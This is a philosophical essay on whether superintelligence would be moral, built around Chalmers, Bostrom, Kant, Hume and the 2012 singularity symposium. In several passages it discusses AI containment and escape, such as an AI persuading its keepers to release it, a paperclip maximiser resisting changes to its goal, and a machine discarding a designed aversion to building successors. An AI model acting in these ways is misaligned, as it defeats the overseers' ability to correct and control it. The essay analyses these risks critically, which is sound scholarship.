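# Kantian and motivational-internalist arguments for benevolent superintelligence in the philosophy of 2010–2012

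## The 2010 debate and the terms it used

Kantian and motivational-internalist arguments for benevolent superintelligence are arguments that a machine far more intelligent than any human would come to act morally because of its intelligence. The Kantian argument starts from Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being acts morally. The internalist argument starts from motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required has at least some motivation to do it. If so, a machine intelligent enough to work out what morality requires, and to judge accordingly, would have some motivation to comply. Most opponents side with David Hume and reply that reason serves whatever ends an agent already has, so a machine could be highly intelligent without caring about morality.

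The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) raised the Kantian possibility in *The Singularity*, an article on what would follow if machines overtook human intelligence. He gave it only a few paragraphs and said that his own sympathies lay more with Hume. Those paragraphs depend on an earlier account of how superintelligence might arise.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends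 on building such a machine early. His best-known remark is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Chalmers ends his quotation of the passage just before that condition, though he devotes two sections of his article to the problem of control.

Chalmers defined three levels of artificial intelligence to turn Good's idea into an argument with numbered premises. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, "AI+" for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises were that there will be AI; that if there is AI, there will be AI+; and that if there is AI+, there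 will be AI++. He concluded that there will be AI++. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He added the condition that nothing stops the process, since a war, a lack of resources or a decision not to continue could halt it at any stage. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

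The explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount, δ. If every machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, enough generations will reach AI++. This depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if, for example, a gain of 10% in one generation led to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. The series would then level off about a fifth above its starting point, without an explosion. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He still found the thesis plausible, partly because small differences in design ability among humans (his example is Alan Turing and an average person) seem to make large differences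 to what they design.

For the purposes of the argument, he measured intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a machine with superintelligent outputs counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. He also warned that growth in one capacity need not bring growth in another. A given measure of intelligence might correlate closely with the ability to calculate and only loosely with wisdom, and a correlation that holds among humans might not hold in machines. One can also ask whether moral goodness correlates with intelligence, and the Kantian argument is in effect an attempt to show that it does.

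### The article and the symposium

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983. It has several meanings, and Chalmers used it for the intelligence explosion. Until 2010 people had discussed the subject mainly outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers wrote his article after being invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published it in 2010.

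The symposium's guest editor, Uziel Awret (2012), recalls in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on a special issue at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity. The commentaries filled two issues of the journal in 2012. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted 26 contributions. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a physicist and a psychiatrist. By his count, about twelve of the articles dealt mainly with whether AI or a singularity would happen, and three with how to bring about a good one. Most contributors therefore treated the values of a superintelligence as a side issue at best.

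### Why the values of a superintelligence mattered

Chalmers argued that what happens in a world with AI++ may depend largely on what the AI++ values, because it would be so powerful. He used "values" broadly, to cover goals, desires and preferences. He recommended running early systems inside a simulated world with no way out, but thought it hopeless to contain an AI++ this way. People would have to observe the system for it to be of any use, and it could then influence them. An AI++ that understood human psychology could work out what to tell its keepers to make them release it.

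The economist Robin Hanson had proposed relying on law instead, arguing that it matters more for AI systems to be law-abiding than to share human values. Chalmers replied that a system much more powerful than humans, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. This reply is strong if a single system, or a group of systems with similar values, has most of the power, but weaker if power is spread among many systems that need a common legal order to deal with one another.

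A system could harm humans without having hostile values. Chalmers imagined one that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and concluded that humans could not expect to survive in the long run. He also noted that humans and machines may compete for space and energy, and a neutral system would have no reason to leave humans the share they need to live. Even if a system valued human life, but only as one instance of conscious or intelligent life, he thought the chances of human survival would be unclear. Starting with good values would not guarantee that later machines kept them, because each generation has to pass its values on, and in a crisis a machine might have to build a powerful successor with no time to get the successor's values right.

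All of this assumes that a machine can have any set of values, no matter how intelligent it is. Chalmers noticed this assumption, which is the one a Kantian would challenge.

### Intelligence, rationality and final goals

The standard example in the debate is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. It would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would bear people no malice, but their welfare would be no part of its goal.

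The machine's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is making paperclips. It will also pursue steel, electricity and perhaps its engineers' goodwill, but only as means, and it will drop any of these when it finds a better way to make paperclips. Instrumental rationality is skill at finding such means. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". By that measure, the paperclip maximiser can be as intelligent as any possible agent.

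Full rationality is more demanding. A fully rational agent responds to all the reasons there are, including any reasons to have some ends rather than others. If there are no reasons of that kind, full rationality puts no limit on final goals, and the paperclip maximiser may be fully rational. But if there is, for example, a reason not to kill several billion people to make paperclips, the machine fails to respond to it and so is not fully rational, however well it plans. One can therefore grant that a fully rational superintelligence would be moral and still ask why a superintelligence should be fully rational. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any degree of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, concerns only instrumental intelligence.

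### Hume and Kant on reason and ends

Hume denied that there are reasons of the kind the Kantian needs. He wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and by passions he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions. A person learns by reasoning what is the case and what causes what, which can change what the person wants, but only indirectly. Someone who longs for a fruit because of its supposed taste will stop longing for it on learning that it tastes bad, and someone who has chosen useless means to an end will choose others. A desire that rests on no factual mistake is not contrary to reason. Hume traced morality to sentiment, especially to the human tendency to share the feelings of others, and did not conclude that it is a sham. A paperclip maximiser makes no factual mistakes and chooses its means well, so on Hume's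 account its reasoning contains no error. It lacks only the sentiments, and no amount of further reasoning need supply them.

Kant thought that reason could do much more. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he wrote that "the will is nothing but practical reason". To will something, on his account, is to act on a principle, and a rational agent can test its principles by asking whether it could also will them as universal law. The test applies whatever the agent wants. Human beings often fail it knowingly because their inclinations conflict with their reason, and so they experience morality as a command. A being governed completely by reason would do what is right without being commanded. Kant also held that the test obliges every agent to treat rational beings as ends in themselves and never merely as means. A machine that treated people as raw material would violate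 this requirement. He meant the moral law to hold for rational beings of any species, so his view can readily be applied to a machine.

In discussions of AI, "Humean" and "Kantian" are often used loosely. For Awret, a Humean approach makes values largely independent of intelligence, for instance by building them into a fixed utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for the agent), while a Kantian approach lets the system revise its values rationally. This use of "Kantian" implies a good deal less than Kant claimed, since a machine that revises its values on reflection might end up with moral values or with stranger ones than it started with.

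### Knowing what is right, being moved by it, and treating humans well

The claim that a superintelligence would be good can mean that it would know what is right, that it would be motivated to do what is right, or that it would treat humans well. To be reassuring, the Kantian and internalist arguments have to link intelligence to all three, and they can fail at more than one step.

Moral knowledge is the easiest thing to grant a superintelligence. Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper that, to the extent that ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than humans do. This condition suggests moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. Even without it, a superintelligence could predict what people would judge after very long and careful reflection, and Bostrom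 suggested asking it to do so. In the same paper, he also said that it would be up to the designers to specify the machine's original motivations. A paperclip maximiser could write the best treatise on ethics in history if doing so helped it make more paperclips. Internalists must either deny that this is possible or say that the machine is only reporting what others would call right and makes no moral judgement of its own.

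A machine moved by what is right might still be bad for humans. Chalmers distinguished what is good for oneself and the people one cares about from what is good from a neutral standpoint. He wrote that replacing all humans with non-human systems would plausibly be bad in the first sense, but that there is a case that it would be good in the second, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Many people will reject that view of value, but if it were true, a perfectly moral superintelligence might see reason to replace the human race.

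A superintelligence could treat people well without being moral. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity, or one particular human, and such a machine would not need any views about right and wrong. Even the paperclip maximiser would treat people well as long as it needed their help to run the factories.

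## Chalmers's conditional argument and the symposium's response

Chalmers turned to Kant at the end of his 2010 article's discussion of how to give machines good values. Until then he had treated a machine's values as something its designers could try to choose. Designers who program a machine directly might write its values into a utility function. They have less control over a machine that learns or evolves, though they can still reward or select for certain behaviour. To keep control as machines improved, some writers, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted proof that a machine would always have benign values and would build only machines that shared them. Chalmers doubted that the first superintelligence would be created so carefully, but thought the proposal was a useful ideal. He also suggested making the first machines strongly averse to creating successors, so that people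 could study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next.

Chalmers then pointed out that he had largely assumed that intelligence and values are independent. If becoming more intelligent changes what a machine values, none of these plans is secure.

### From an intelligence explosion to a morality explosion

Chalmers first argued, without relying on Kant's ethics, that if some values are more rational than others and more intelligent systems tend to be more rational, then intelligence constrains values. A sufficiently intelligent machine might then reject its predecessors' values as irrational. Chalmers thought this was bad because people would find it harder to constrain the values of later machines, but good because those values might be better.

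He used Kant's own view to illustrate how the values might get better. Chalmers stated the argument in a few sentences of prose, although he had numbered the premises of his argument for superintelligence. With numbers it would be:

1. More intelligent systems tend to be more rational.
2. A fully rational system is fully moral.
3. A fully moral system is benign.
4. So an intelligence explosion will bring a "morality explosion" with it, and the resulting superintelligent systems will be benign.

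Chalmers claimed only that people could expect superintelligent machines to be moral if Kant was right and if intelligence correlates with rationality. He gave no argument that moral machines would also be benign, saying only that they "presumably" would be. That step raises further problems about what a perfectly moral machine would do with human beings.

A designer who cannot tell whether Hume or Kant was right still has good reason to try to build in good values, because if Hume was right, the machine will not reason its way to them unaided. If Kant was right, the machine will keep the good values and correct the bad ones, so the designer loses little by trying. The worst case for the designer falls between the two views, where reasoning changes a machine's values but not in the direction of morality. A machine might then decide that its built-in aversion to creating successors was irrational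 and drop it. Its designers would have lost control without the machine becoming any kinder.

### Chalmers's reservations

Chalmers listed his doubts about the argument in one short paragraph. One doubt is that a machine could be intelligent without being rational, for example by planning brilliantly for ends that there is decisive reason not to have.

He also suggested that Kant may be "invoking a distinctive sort of rationality", one that already includes morality and need not correlate with intelligence. This is probably his most serious doubt, because it means the argument may use "rational" in two senses. People who expect intelligent machines to be rational usually mean instrumentally rational, and Hume's followers can accept that and deny that anything moral follows. If being rational instead means obeying the moral law, Kant's premise becomes easy to accept, but progress in mathematics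 and engineering is then no evidence that machines are becoming more rational. A Kantian has to show that the two kinds of rationality cannot be separated. Kant thought he could, arguing that anyone who acts for reasons at all is already committed to morality.

Chalmers also wrote that even if intelligence and values are not independent, it does not follow that intelligence correlates with morality. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny each time to swap one fruit for another they prefer. A trader can keep offering swaps until the person runs out of money. A more intelligent person might notice this and give up one of the preferences. Intelligence would then have changed what the person wants without making them more generous. The paperclip maximiser's preference for more paperclips over fewer is already consistent, so a requirement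 of consistency would not change it.

Finally, one can reject Kant's view outright. Chalmers leaned that way, but said he could not be certain and that the dispute between Hume and Kant about the rationality of values might have "enormous practical consequences".

In a footnote he made a separate point about how machines work, which has little to do with Kant. He described a Humean architecture as a design in which goals and desires are independent of theoretical reason (working out what is true) and instrumental reason (working out how to get what one wants). A program with a fixed utility function and a separate planner would be an example. People who discuss the values of AI tend to assume such a design, and Chalmers agreed that it is possible, "at least in limited systems". But he did not find it obvious that all AIs will have a Humean architecture, that humans have one, or that it is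 an effective way to build AI.

The footnote gives the Kantian only limited support. If a machine's goals are tied to its beliefs and reasoning, learning more may change those goals in any direction. People reason their way into cruel ideologies as well as out of them. The footnote's qualification about limited systems is more useful. A chess program can have a Humean design, but this does not show that a superintelligence can. The claim that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal therefore needs a further argument, which Bostrom offered two years later.

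### Degrees of rationality

Chalmers's doubts mostly concern whether the premises are true, but there is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Kant's premise is about a *fully* rational system, while an intelligence explosion produces increasingly rational systems, if the premise about intelligence is correct. A superintelligence can be far ahead of humans without being fully rational, so what holds of a fully rational system may not hold of it. For example, an agent that responds correctly to every reason except the reasons against killing people is almost fully rational by a simple count of reasons.

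An agent can also become more rational without becoming more moral. A burglar who learns to plan carefully and to check his beliefs about the alarm system has become more rational in two respects, but householders are worse off. Kantians may reply that people act wrongly because inclination overcomes their reason, so whatever strengthens reason against inclination makes them more moral. But a burglar who overcomes his impatience has also strengthened reason against inclination. Kant himself remarked in the *Groundwork* that a cool head makes a scoundrel far more dangerous. Chalmers did not supply the further premise the Kantian needs, that an agent's conduct improves steadily as it becomes more rational, or at least becomes good well before the agent is perfectly rational.

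### Correlations that do not carry over

Chalmers said that intelligence might correlate with rationality. Suppose we also weaken the claim about full rationality to say that more rational agents tend to be more moral. It does not follow that more intelligent agents tend to be more moral, because two traits can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other.

Statisticians measure correlation with a coefficient, *r*, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in exact proportion, 0 when neither has any linear relation to the other, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Given the correlation of A with B and of B with C, the correlation of A with C can be no lower than this:

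r(AC) ≥ r(AB)·r(BC) − √((1 − r(AB)²)(1 − r(BC)²))

Chalmers gives no figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and rationality is 0.7, as is the correlation between rationality and morality. Most social scientists would call both strong. The lowest possible correlation between intelligence and morality is the product of the two, 0.49, minus the square root of (1 − 0.49)(1 − 0.49), which is 0.51. The result is −0.02, so two strong correlations are compatible with no correlation between intelligence and morality, or a very slightly negative one. If both correlations are 0.9, the lower bound is 0.81 − 0.19, or 0.62. Adding a third correlation of 0.9, between being moral and being good for humans, reduces the guaranteed minimum to about 0.22.

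Suppose that people score an agent's rationality by adding its skill at choosing means to the soundness of its ends, and that the two vary independently and to the same extent. Each then correlates with the total at about 0.71. If intelligence is skill at choosing means and morality is soundness of ends, both correlate strongly with rationality, but their correlation with each other is zero. This example has the same structure as Chalmers's worry about a kind of rationality that already includes morality.

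These are worst cases. If intelligence is related to morality only through rationality, the expected correlation is the product of the two correlations, 0.49 or 0.81, and a Kantian might be content with the higher figure. But a correlation describes a population and allows for exceptions. Even at 0.81, about a third of the variation in morality has no linear relation to intelligence. If the future depends on one very powerful machine, it matters little that intelligent machines are moral on average.

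In his formal treatment of the intelligence explosion, Chalmers defined a stricter relation, "loose tracking". Among systems of a certain kind, one quantity loosely tracks another if, for any level of the second, there is some level of the first beyond which every system exceeds that level of the second. Loose tracking is transitive. If rationality loosely tracks morality, then for any level of morality, some level of rationality guarantees it, and if intelligence loosely tracks rationality, some level of intelligence guarantees that level of rationality. The argument is then valid, but its premises are very strong. They require that, above some level of intelligence, every machine descended from human designs meets the chosen moral standard, however its makers built it. Chalmers used the definition for cognitive capacities and did not extend it to morality.

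He noted, however, that an ability can also explode indirectly. Happiness might not increase with a machine's ability to design other machines, but the ability to create happy machines might, and happiness could then explode if the designers chose to use that ability. One could say the same of morality, since a superintelligence would presumably know how to build a moral machine, but it would also have to want to build one. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely reason an intelligence explosion might not happen, and it is an even more obvious obstacle to a morality explosion. A paperclip maximiser may be able to design a moral machine, but it would have no reason to build one unless that machine made paperclips.

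### Kantian ideas in the symposium

Some contributors to the symposium came close to the Kantian argument, and one defended a version of it. In his introduction, Awret discussed the contrast between Hume and Kant and found something Kantian in the work of two of these contributors, although he thought most AI researchers lean towards Hume.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, had proposed a type of self-improving program called a Gödel machine. Awret called these machines Kantian because they can rewrite their own value functions, and added that they would still be Kantian in this sense if they decided to rid the planet of biological life. He also thought that preventing them from changing their values would make them considerably less capable. If so, designers face a hard choice, because a machine with secure values may lose out to one that is free to revise them. But a machine that judges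 proposed new values by its current ones is working out how best to serve the ends it already has, as Hume's reasoner does.

The other, the physicist Frank Tipler, claimed in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (Tipler 2012) that an ethical system is built into science and into rationality itself, and that it will stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". He called the distinction between facts and values nonsense. He started from the physicist Richard Feynman's account of scientific honesty, which requires scientists to report the evidence against a theory as well as the evidence for it. Tipler took rules like this to be moral commands that apply to all rational thought, and held that a program without them would not be intelligent. He then argued that destroying other rational beings would make such honesty impossible, so a truly rational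 machine could not do it.

The first half of this has some truth in it, since a machine that ignored unwelcome evidence would make mistakes, and one that made enough of them would not be very intelligent. But a machine can be honest with itself while deceiving everyone else, as a competent spy must. It can also carry on research without human colleagues once it is better at research than they are. Tipler admitted that humans have this ethical system in their brains but do not always use it, so he needs some reason to think that machines always will. The demands of science are not such a reason, since scientists who were scrupulous about their data have designed nuclear weapons.

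Chalmers did not answer this part of the argument. He said he lacked the expertise to assess Tipler's physics, but he expected most physicists to question some of its key claims. He added that even if the physics were sound, it would at most require intelligence not based on carbon, which might be no greater than human intelligence. He did not return to Kant when he discussed how to secure a good outcome, and he did not mention Kant or Hume elsewhere in the reply. He said he kept the discussion of outcomes short because most of the contributors who wrote on the subject had not engaged his article in depth. He considered this appropriate, since the article had the least to say on that subject.

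Chalmers missed a good opportunity to use the Kantian argument in his answer to the philosopher Jesse Prinz. As Chalmers reports it, Prinz argued that if a singularity is likely, humans are probably already living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who are likely to destroy it before its inhabitants become a threat to them. Chalmers answered that such beings would probably run most of their simulations without watching them, perhaps overnight, and would have little to fear from them. He did not suggest that beings so intelligent might think it wrong to destroy a world full of people. Yet in 2010 he had written that if humans ever ran a simulation with conscious inhabitants, switching it off would be a form of genocide, and on the Kantian view a superintelligence should be at least as able to recognize this.

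### Values from outside, and law without shared values

Other contributors thought that values come from something other than intelligence. According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield held that consciousness is crucial for values and wisdom. If she was right, a machine could pass every behavioural test of superintelligence and still have no values in the full sense, moral or immoral, although its behaviour might be just as dangerous.

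As Chalmers describes his view, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen held that values require a rich environmental context. A machine without values would lack something it needs to grow more intelligent, so an intelligence explosion would slow down and level off. Chalmers answered that a machine with such an environment would not have this problem. Designers could give it a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or could simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain.

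Heylighen in effect makes values a condition of great intelligence, whereas Kantians expect rational thought to produce them. But even if he was right, values of any kind might be enough. A paperclip maximiser with factories, suppliers and competitors has a rich environment and a strong reason to learn about it. The reply to Heylighen also creates a difficulty for Chalmers's 2010 safety proposals, which were to develop the first machines in simulated worlds and give them as little information about humans as possible. A simulated world could perhaps be rich without containing anything human, but a machine that formed its values there might have little to guide it in dealing with people.

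Hanson had suggested that people rely on law instead of shared values. Chalmers criticised the suggestion in 2010, and Hanson developed it in the symposium. In Chalmers's account, Hanson compares the conflict between humans and machines with the conflict between generations. The old want to keep their power as the young grow stronger, and can do so through familiar social arrangements, such as contracts under which they pay the young to preserve certain loyalties. Awret reports that such contracts might oblige superintelligent machines to upload people, transferring their minds to computers. Hanson's proposal would be attractive if it worked, because people could rely on it without first settling whether reason leads to morality.

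Chalmers objected that young people, unlike the machines, are not far more powerful than the generation before them. He thought humans might have too little to offer in payment, and he still doubted that such machines would respect human law. That would depend on the machines' values, which brings back the problem of values. Even similar values might not be enough, and Chalmers pointed to the history of relations between indigenous and invading peoples, who were all human and had much in common.

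Kant's view would help Hanson here. On that view, a fully rational machine would keep its contracts even if it could safely break them, because a promise that one does not intend to keep is Kant's best-known example of conduct that fails the test of universal law. A Humean machine will keep them only if doing so serves its goals. Hanson's proposal therefore depends more on the machines' motives than it seems to, at least once the machines are much stronger than the people they deal with.

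The remaining two contributors who wrote mainly about securing a good outcome relied on control. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans that would stop anyone from building a more advanced one until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thought a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary machine of equal intelligence, and that more intelligent machines would probably exist by the time it was ready. Roman Yampolskiy, who analysed how to confine an AI, thought people should never release one, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he expected somebody to produce an unconfined machine eventually anyway and thought it would be better if the first one were benign.

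### Shanahan's post-reflective machine

In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) argued that a more advanced kind of mind would have different motives, though not that it would be moral. He wanted to describe a mind superior to the human mind in kind, which could not be produced merely by making human minds faster, larger or more numerous. Humans can distinguish how things seem from how they are, which allows them to form and test hypotheses, but also to wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything they perceive is an illusion. In Shanahan's view, people who take this thought seriously come to believe in a self that is self-sufficient and cut off from the world, and they inherit a set of unsolved philosophical problems about mind and body.

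He called such people reflective. A *post-reflective* mind has had the same thought and moved past it. It can still tell itself apart from others for practical purposes, but it no longer believes in a metaphysical division between self and world. Shanahan drew the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and from Buddhism (*satori* is a Zen word for awakening). He thought that very few humans, if any, have reached this condition, because they evolved to protect a single body and its offspring. A machine might reach it more easily. He imagined a society of digital beings that regularly split in two and merge with one another, keeping their memories. These beings could do science together, but they would care little whether a particular self survives.

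Shanahan claimed little about the motives of such a machine. He argued that a conscious and reflective being can aspire to be free of suffering altogether, and will want to become post-reflective once it understands what this means. Its motives after that "would be unlikely to resemble those of any anthropocentric stereotype". He had named two such stereotypes at the start of the article, the benevolent AI that acts in humanity's best interests and the psychopathic AI that is ruthlessly selfish, so he was not predicting benevolence. He also saw no reason to expect a post-reflective machine to want to reproduce or modify itself. He thought that if all machines of superior intelligence were like this, the intelligence explosion would stop at AI+ and never reach AI++. But he allowed that a machine might reach AI++ before it became post-reflective, and he said that he was not making empirical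 predictions.

Shanahan agreed with the Kantian that an advanced mind cannot have just any outlook. He suggested that only certain kinds of organisation can support open-ended creative thought, and that the development from pre-reflective to reflective to post-reflective may be the only path through the space of possible minds. If this is right, some combinations of motive and intelligence that seem possible in theory are not possible in practice. But he allowed that people might build powerful and destructive machines that never leave the earlier stages, and the argument does not apply to those machines.

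Humans might not be safe with a post-reflective machine either. If it no longer cared about its own survival, it might leave people in peace, or it might not see why their survival mattered. Shanahan mentions the Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in South Vietnam to protest religious oppression. The monk's composure suggested little regard for his own life, but he was also acting for others. Shanahan explains how a machine might come to lack concern for itself, but not why it would have the monk's concern for others.

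### Predicting what a superintelligence will believe

Chalmers found it striking that Shanahan's superintelligent beings seem to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself finds most attractive. He wrote that by the same reasoning he might predict that AI++ systems "will certainly be dualists", since he is sympathetic to dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. He thought it more likely that systems so much more intelligent than humans would have philosophical insights that nobody has anticipated.

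The joke also applies to someone who predicts that a superintelligence will share the predictor's ethics. A utilitarian may expect it to maximise happiness and a Kantian may expect it to respect persons, and each may feel that the machine's intelligence supports their theory. There is nothing wrong with making such a prediction. Suppose a philosopher is 60% confident in a moral theory and thinks that, if it is true, a superintelligence has a 95% chance of accepting it. She should then be 57% confident that the theory is true and that the superintelligence will accept it. But she would be wrong to treat this prediction as further evidence for the theory, because it depends on the confidence she already had in the theory. A rival who is equally confident in an incompatible theory can make the same calculation, and at most one of the two theories is true.

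The objection is weaker against an argument that does not start from the favoured ethics. Shanahan's reasons concerned the kinds of organisation that sophisticated thought requires, and pointing out that he likes the conclusion does not show where those reasons fail. Similarly, a Kantian claims to derive morality from commitments that every agent must have. A critic may well be suspicious when such a derivation arrives at the morality its author already believed in, but still has to find the faulty step.

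If Chalmers was right that a superintelligence would have unforeseen insights, even a successful Kantian argument would offer limited reassurance, because the machine might be moral in a way that people could not predict and would not recognise. The objection also applies to Humeans. Their claim that no amount of thought could lead a paperclip maximiser to care about anything else assumes that a far better mind would find no reasons of the kind Hume denied. Humeans can answer that they are predicting what the machine will want, whatever moral theory it comes to accept. That answer works only if a machine can conclude that it ought to stop making paperclips without being at all moved to stop, which motivational internalists deny.

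## Whether acting at all commits an agent to morality

Chalmers took the premise that a fully rational system is fully moral from Kant and did not argue for it. Its best modern support is constitutivism, the view that norms, perhaps moral ones, follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. Constitutivists often compare agency with a game. Someone who keeps moving her rook diagonally is not playing chess, so anyone who plays chess has to accept the rule about rooks. But she can also give up chess, and then the rule no longer applies to her. As Ferrero explained in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), constitutivists therefore have to show both that moral norms follow from the nature of agency and that people cannot give up agency the way they can give up chess.

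If both claims hold for machines too, a paperclip maximiser would, by planning and acting, already have accepted norms that forbid it to turn people into paperclips. It would only have to understand what it was already doing, which a superintelligence should be good at. It would not have to discover moral facts that hold independently of agents. Ferrero, in *Constitutivism, Moral*, counts doing without such facts among the promises of constitutivism.

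### From freedom to the moral law

Kant gave the original argument in the third part of the *Groundwork*. He defined the will as a power to cause things, which living beings have insofar as they are rational. A will is free if nothing alien to it determines what it causes, and a person's own desires count as alien in this sense. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Every cause acts according to some law, so a free will does too.
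2. The law of a free will cannot come from outside the will, or the will would not be free.
3. So a free will gives itself its own law.
4. Since nothing outside the will dictates the content of this law, the will can require only that its principles have the form of a law, which means that it could will them as laws for everyone.
5. That requirement is the basic principle of morality, so a free will is a will under moral laws.

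Kant argued that a rational being has to think of itself as free whenever it judges or decides, though he did not claim to have proved that anyone is free. An engineer who works out that a bridge will hold cannot believe that a hypnotist put this conclusion into her head and still treat it as her own judgement. Kant thought the same was true of decisions, and that any being that can act only "under the idea of freedom" is subject to every law that would hold for a being that really was free. He refused to base the argument on what people happen to be like, so if it works, it should also work for machines, even though his definition refers to living beings.

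He then worried that he had argued in a circle, by assuming freedom for the sake of the moral law and deriving the moral law from freedom. He answered that people can consider themselves from two standpoints: as parts of nature, governed by natural causes, and as thinkers in an "intelligible" world whose laws come from reason alone. A machine could presumably take up both standpoints. Even if it read its own code and predicted its next decision, it would still have to make that decision.

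The move from judgement to ends is harder to accept. A paperclip maximiser can judge for itself whether an alloy will bend, just as the engineer does, and it has to treat the choice between two factories as open. But it can do both without treating its goal as open. Kant observed that rules of skill apply whether or not the end is good, since a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are equally good if each achieves its purpose. His argument needs a will that questions its purposes, and an agent can be skilled without having one.

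Even if the maximiser did question its goal, Kant's test might not condemn it. It could adopt the maxim of turning any matter within reach into paperclips, people included. It could also will that every rational being do the same, since this would produce more paperclips, and it would accept being turned into paperclips itself. The test does better with deception, because a lying promise works only if people believe promises, and nobody would if everyone lied when it suited them. A machine that obeyed the test might therefore refuse to lie to its keepers and still use them as raw material. Kantians can correctly answer that this would treat people merely as means, but they then need to show that the machine has to treat people as ends.

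### The holy will

Kant contrasted human wills with a "holy will", such as God's, which always chooses what reason recognises as good. The moral law holds for a holy will too, but "ought" does not apply to it, because it already wants to do what the law requires. A holy will is the nearest thing in Kant to a fully rational machine, and almost by definition it fits the premise that a fully rational system is fully moral.

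A superintelligence might lack a holy will even if it had no body. Kant blamed wrongdoing on inclinations, which depend on sensation, and wrote that if he belonged only to the intelligible world, all his actions would conform to the moral law. A machine need not feel hunger, fear or lust, but a goal that a programmer installed is as alien to pure reason as hunger is, and more persistent, because eating relieves hunger. A machine with such a goal would be in the human position or a worse one. Without the goal, it would act morally if reason can move an agent unaided, as Kant believed, but would do nothing if Hume was right that reason cannot.

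Kant offered some support for his view from everyday life. He wrote that even the most wicked scoundrel, when shown examples of honesty and kindness, wishes to be like that too, though his inclinations prevent it. This may be true of most scoundrels, but Kant had ruled out appeals to human psychology in an argument about all rational beings, and the scoundrel is no guide to a machine that never had a human childhood.

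### Korsgaard's argument

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard rebuilt Kant's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She thought Kant had shown that a free will needs a law, but not yet that the law has to be a moral one. Any law is universal over some domain, and the domain can be small. A person who treats each desire as a reason while it lasts has a law of a kind, and so does an egoist whose law covers only the interests of her own life. A moral law has to cover all rational beings. Korsgaard tried to reach it in the following way:

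1. A reflective agent can act on a desire only if it takes the desire to be a reason.
2. It takes a desire to be a reason only in the light of a practical identity, a description under which it values itself.
3. It can treat such an identity as a source of reasons only if it values its own humanity, meaning its nature as a creature that needs reasons and identities.
4. Reasons are public, so one agent's humanity gives reasons to other agents.
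5. So a reflective agent has to value humanity in others as well as in itself.

She started from the difference between people and other animals. A hungry dog sees food and eats it, but a hungry person can step back from her hunger and ask whether to eat. Being hungry doesn't settle that question, so she needs a reason, and her reasons come from who she takes herself to be. A psychiatrist has reason to keep her patients' secrets, and a parent has reason to get up in the night. Each is also obliged not to do anything that would make it impossible to keep thinking of herself in that way.

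Most of these identities depend on birth or choice, and people sometimes give them up. But a reflective creature always needs some identity, because without one it would have no reasons and could not act. Korsgaard inferred that anyone who takes any of their identities seriously has to think it matters that creatures of their kind live by such identities. She returned to this step in *Valuing Our Humanity*, writing that people who treat what is good for them as worthy of rational pursuit express the value they necessarily place on themselves. She usually wrote about human beings, but the argument depends on their reflective nature, so it should also apply to a reflective machine.

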